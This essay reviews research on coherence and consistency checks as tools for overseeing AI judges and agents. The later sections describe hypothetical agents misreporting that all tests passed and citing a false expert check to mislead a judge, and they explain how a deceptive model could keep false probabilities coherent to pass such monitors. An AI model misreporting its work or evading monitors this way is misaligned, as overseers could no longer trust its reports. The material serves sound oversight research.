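A model can eliminate a coherence penalty without learning anything about the world. For example, a judge that gave every report the same coherent probabilities would have no penalty, but it could not distinguish honest reports from deceptive ones.

Kim and colleagues' loss has the same weakness, since a model that always gives each of five options 20% never drifts. Paleka and colleagues raise the problem for their own metrics and suggest that an adversarial model could choose the checks. They also expect many different checks to be hard to satisfy without a consistent model of the world. Adding checks exposes a forecaster that answers 50% to everything, but no number of them can expose one whose fixed answers are coherent. Liao and colleagues ran into this problem when their consistency training left Qwen3-8B reporting a violation for almost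 every list of rules.

Andrews accepts that coherence is not enough and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. Yuan and colleagues' loss is one way to combine a consistency term with other signals. In the example with forecasts of 0.90 and 0.20, answering 0.5 to both questions is perfectly consistent but has the highest loss of the four options, because it scores badly on the outcome and is far from the original forecasts.

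Scoring forecasts against outcomes can also encourage uninformative answers if the formula lets a model avoid any penalty. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a model to name an outcome, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and give a confidence q. A right answer scored 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scored −q², so an answer with zero confidence always scored zero, whatever outcome the model named. When training used only this score, the model explored too little on hard questions, so the final reward added credit for naming the right outcome.

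### Coherence as a by-product of accuracy

Training for accuracy can improve coherence, since probabilities that are close to the truth can contradict each other only slightly. Yuan and colleagues' version without the consistency term still removed about half of the sum violations and over a third of the nesting violations. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* rewarded a small Qwen model for accurate forecasts on about 52,000 questions from the news. The model became more consistent overall, but its violations of the complement rule grew. Smaller errors overall don't guarantee fewer violations of every rule, and the training questions asked for names and places, not for probabilities of a statement and its negation.

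## Can coherence checks help people oversee AI systems?

People who oversee an AI system may be unable to tell whether its answers are right, because the system knows more than they do or because the truth won't be known for years. They can often still see that two answers conflict. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. Even someone who knows nothing about football can see that, to be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

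In every check that Fluri and colleagues used, a person verifies that some inputs are related, works out how the correct outputs must then be related, and looks for outputs that break that relation. A single violation proves that at least one output is wrong. They tried the checks on chess, forecasting and legal decisions, with models that are now old.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human. It scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and few people could say whether a given score is right. But some pairs of positions must get the same score. Swapping the two players' positions shouldn't change the score, and neither should rotating or reflecting a board if it has no pawns and castling is impossible. The score also shouldn't change after a player makes the only legal move or the move that Leela ranks best.

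| Check | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. Having Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that evolved boards to maximize the disagreement between Leela's evaluations found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Anyone checking a very strong system may therefore need to search for contradictions deliberately instead of relying on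 random samples.

In the forecasting test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions about events and quantities years ahead. The table gives the share of cases with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, GPT-4 had to write out the opposite question first and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, opposite question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
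| Rewordings get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals move one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Fluri and colleagues read the last row as a sign that complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. But that check is also stricter, because its score is the square root of the gap between the two products. A gap of just over 0.04 therefore puts the score above 0.2, while a negation has to be off by more than 0.2. The new prompt nearly eliminated large negation errors but did not help with the other rules, so an overseer can't take success on one rule as evidence that a model follows the others.

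One of the two legal tests used a small language model that predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact of the case rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model attended to most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. In the other test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and then to invented versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, it denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the record was worse, a mistake that people can recognize without knowing which suspects should get bail.

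### Searching a model's activations for the truth

Consistency can also help researchers search for what a model represents as true. A model trained to produce text that human raters like may state falsehoods that the raters can't detect, even if it represents the truth internally. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for that representation without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the complement rule.

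The method turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) for each text, and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the final word itself matters less. A probe, which is a small classifier, then turns the activations into a probability that each text is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training minimizes the average of

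[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes pairs of probabilities that don't sum to 1. The second penalizes uncertainty, since otherwise the probe could assign 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall.

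The loss has two weaknesses. It is the same for 0.9 and 0.2 as for 0.2 and 0.9, so it doesn't show whether a high output means true or false, and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. It also penalizes justified uncertainty. A probe that correctly gives 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.09, while a probe that gives 1 to a false statement and 0 to its negation has a loss of zero.

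Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other. Each pair of probabilities sums to 1 and contains a zero, so the loss is zero, which is the best a probe for truth could achieve.

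This proves only that such probes are possible. To test whether training finds them, Farquhar and colleagues gave a model movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Two standard clustering methods learned to detect the random word, as did contrast-consistent search in many runs, depending on its random starting point, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion of the review, which was also random. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. This is worrying for oversight because reports by AI agents contain many opinions about whether the work went well.

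### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to exclude arbitrary features by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole set of examples at once and gives the labels the score

α × Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | exampleᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

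where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high if a pretrained language model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a concept the model already has. A contradiction might be two different answers to one math problem that are both marked correct.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and changes any labels that now conflict. It keeps these changes if the score rises, and occasionally keeps them even if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. The model then trains on the final labels. The table gives the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 models after this training, next to that of the best probes from contrast-consistent search.

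| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the math solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is the answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The supplied labels were correct for the first two tasks and came from individual human raters for the third. People are bad at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, with an estimated accuracy of 60%, while the method reached about 80%. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. Another reward model did the scoring, so the test doesn't show that people would have found the assistant as safe.

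Logical consistency contributed less to the method's success than its name suggests, and Wen and colleagues credit most of that success to the labels' predicting one another. Removing the penalty for contradictions lowered accuracy only moderately on the question-answering task. The penalty was essential on the helpfulness task, because without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this approach can work. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and proves that self-improvement succeeds if the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the data well.

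The method fails if the model lacks the concept being judged or if that concept isn't natural to it. Wen and colleagues built a test that counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one. They didn't tell the model this rule, and it did no better than guessing. A judge could have the same difficulty with a developer's unusual house rule.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this kind under less favourable conditions. They replaced internal coherence maximization with a procedure that takes less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate, so their results are only indirect evidence about internal coherence maximization itself. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen math solution, most methods lost over ten percentage points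 of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

In the test closest to oversight, the methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Because real logs contain few attacks, at least 99% of the training examples in the harder versions were safe. In those versions, no unsupervised method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87% on the bigger of two models. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can stay hidden, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to test them against.

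### A predictor whose training penalizes contradictions

Scientist AI, a design from the research organization LawZero, applies coherence during training rather than afterwards. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the requirements for the design's central part, the Predictor, and argue that it would be safe, but they do not present a working system.

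The training data is first converted to separate claims from facts. If an author writes that a drug is harmless, the data records that the author wrote this, and "the drug is harmless" becomes a separate statement whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the data as facts. The aim is to train a model that explains what people say instead of imitating it.

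The training objective is zero only if the Predictor's probabilities equal the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and all the data. Those probabilities are coherent, so a Predictor that contradicts itself is always penalized. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor gives each a probability and averages over them. If an explanation sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, its probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalizes it.

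When people use the system, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if a guardrail releases an answer and the probability if the guardrail withholds it. The guardrail then compares the log-odds of the two. If the probabilities are 1.0% and 0.4%, the log-odds differ by 0.92, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons to expect safety. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so nothing pushes the Predictor to steer events. And to get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm again and again, in ways that fit together, and they argue that very few possible Predictors do this. Their theorem says that

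probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error occurred in 1% of Predictors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000. But a neural network's errors are rarely independent. One mistaken belief, for example that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000 without any contradiction. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but its result then depends entirely on C and R, which they say nobody can compute directly in practice. They also exclude misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, and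 the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

Coherence is therefore only part of this argument. The best models in Potash's test were already nearly coherent without such training. The Predictor would differ from them because it would not be rewarded for influencing the world.

### One report and two questions

Most developers have to work with the judges they already have, and if a judge's probabilities are incoherent, the wording of a question can determine whether a human reviews a report. Suppose a developer sends a report to a human reviewer if it is at least 50% likely to be dishonest. In separate requests, the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to both "the report is honest" and "the report is not honest". A developer who asks only about the first statement would infer a 0.4 chance of dishonesty and not send the report, while one who asks only about the second would send it.

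Repairing the numbers by squared distance, rescaling or log-odds gives 0.5 for both claims. This is exactly the threshold, so the report goes to a reviewer only because the rule is "at least 0.5" and not "more than 0.5". Whether 0.5 is a good estimate depends on what caused the incoherence. If the judge leans toward "yes" equally on both questions, the two errors cancel and the repair is right. If it handles negated questions badly, as GPT-5.1 seemed to when forecasting, the 0.4 from the plain question is a better estimate than the repaired 0.5. A developer can find out which is true of a judge only from past reports with known answers.

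Asking again helps if the conflict is noise. If each answer has a random error of 0.10, the sum of two answers has an error of about 0.14, so an excess of 0.20 could easily be chance. Averaging four answers to each question cuts the error in the sum to 0.07, and if the excess is still 0.20, chance is a poor explanation. The repeats should use different wordings, since many models give the same answer to the same prompt. Potash concludes that averaging would remove much of GLM 5.3's incoherence but leave most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Asking both questions in one conversation would probably produce answers of 0.6 and 0.4, or the reverse, depending on which question came first.

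Only a human review adds new evidence about the report. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1 and missing a dishonest report as a loss of 2. If reviewers always catch dishonesty, it makes sense to review a report when the probability that it is dishonest is above 0.5. If the correct probability lies between the judge's two answers of 0.4 and 0.6, the contradiction hardly matters, because choosing wrongly adds at most 0.2 to the expected loss, a fifth of the loss from a review. The contradiction matters more if the judge has misread the report and the correct probability is, say, 0.9. Skipping the review then has an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 1 for reviewing. This possibility deserves some weight, since larger contradictions tended to come with larger errors in Potash's test.

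The number of reports people would need to review depends heavily on the judge. In Li and colleagues' test of text classifiers, Jev put a statement and its negation on the same side of 0.5 in 32 of 480 pairs, and Qwen's next-token readout did so in 200. If these rates held for agents' reports and each report took six minutes to read, reviewing every conflict would take about 7 hours per thousand reports with Jev and 42 with Qwen.

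For a judge like Jev, the best default seems to be to send these conflicts to a person, and to repair the answers when both already point to the same action. For a judge like Qwen, the developer should first change the readout or the judge. A lower threshold changes which conflicts matter. If the developer reviews every report with at least a 5% chance of dishonesty, answers of 0.6 for "honest" and 0.6 for "not honest" both lead to a review. With answers of 0.97 and 0.08, only the second leads to a review, because the first implies a 3% chance of dishonesty and the second implies 8%.

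All this assumes that the reviewer can work out the right answer. Consistency checks are most appealing for questions that the system can answer better than its overseers, but on those questions a reviewer may see the conflict and still not know which answer to believe.

### Errors that cause no contradiction

Coherence checks miss any error that all of a judge's answers share. Fluri and colleagues say that passing simple checks does not justify absolute trust.

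Such errors are especially likely when the judge and the agent have the same blind spot. Suppose both come from the same base model, and both misread a test log in which a skipped test looks like a passed one. The agent reports that all the tests passed. The judge assigns a probability of 0.95 to "honest" and 0.05 to "not honest", and it will give similar answers however the question is reworded. A second judge from a different developer might notice the skipped test.

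An agent can also mislead a judge without making the judge's probabilities incoherent. If a report confidently states that an independent expert has checked the work, the judge may raise its probability for "honest" and lower the one for "not honest" by the same amount, so the sum stays at 1. The probes that learned Alice's opinion failed in this way, giving consistent answers that had nothing to do with the review.

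Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could eventually detect lies, assuming that it is easier to answer consistently when telling the truth. This is plausible for long interrogations about details, but much less so for probabilities, because a model that falsely gives a claim a probability of 0.9 only has to give its negation 0.1 to be consistent. And if developers reward judges or agents for passing the checks, training will favour consistent answers whether they are true or false.

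### Better oversight or only better forecasts?

No study discussed so far has measured whether coherence checks help people catch more misbehaviour by AI systems. Most of the gains in accuracy were in forecasts of public events. Liao and colleagues made judges of AI responses more consistent, but their cases had no established correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model, which is a kind of judge, and evaluated the assistant trained with it. Canavan and colleagues' test with malicious commands comes closest to oversight, but it evaluated unsupervised detectors, not people using coherence checks, and the results were poor.

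Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would collect records of AI agents in which they already know every violation, and give three groups of reviewers the same fixed number of hours. One group would read the records a judge rates most likely to contain a violation, another would read those on which the judge contradicts itself most, and the third would read a mixture. The number of violations each group caught would show whether the contradictions give reviewers useful information beyond the judge's probabilities. The records should include agents that try to mislead the judge, since a check that works only on honest mistakes could make reviewers too confident about the rest.
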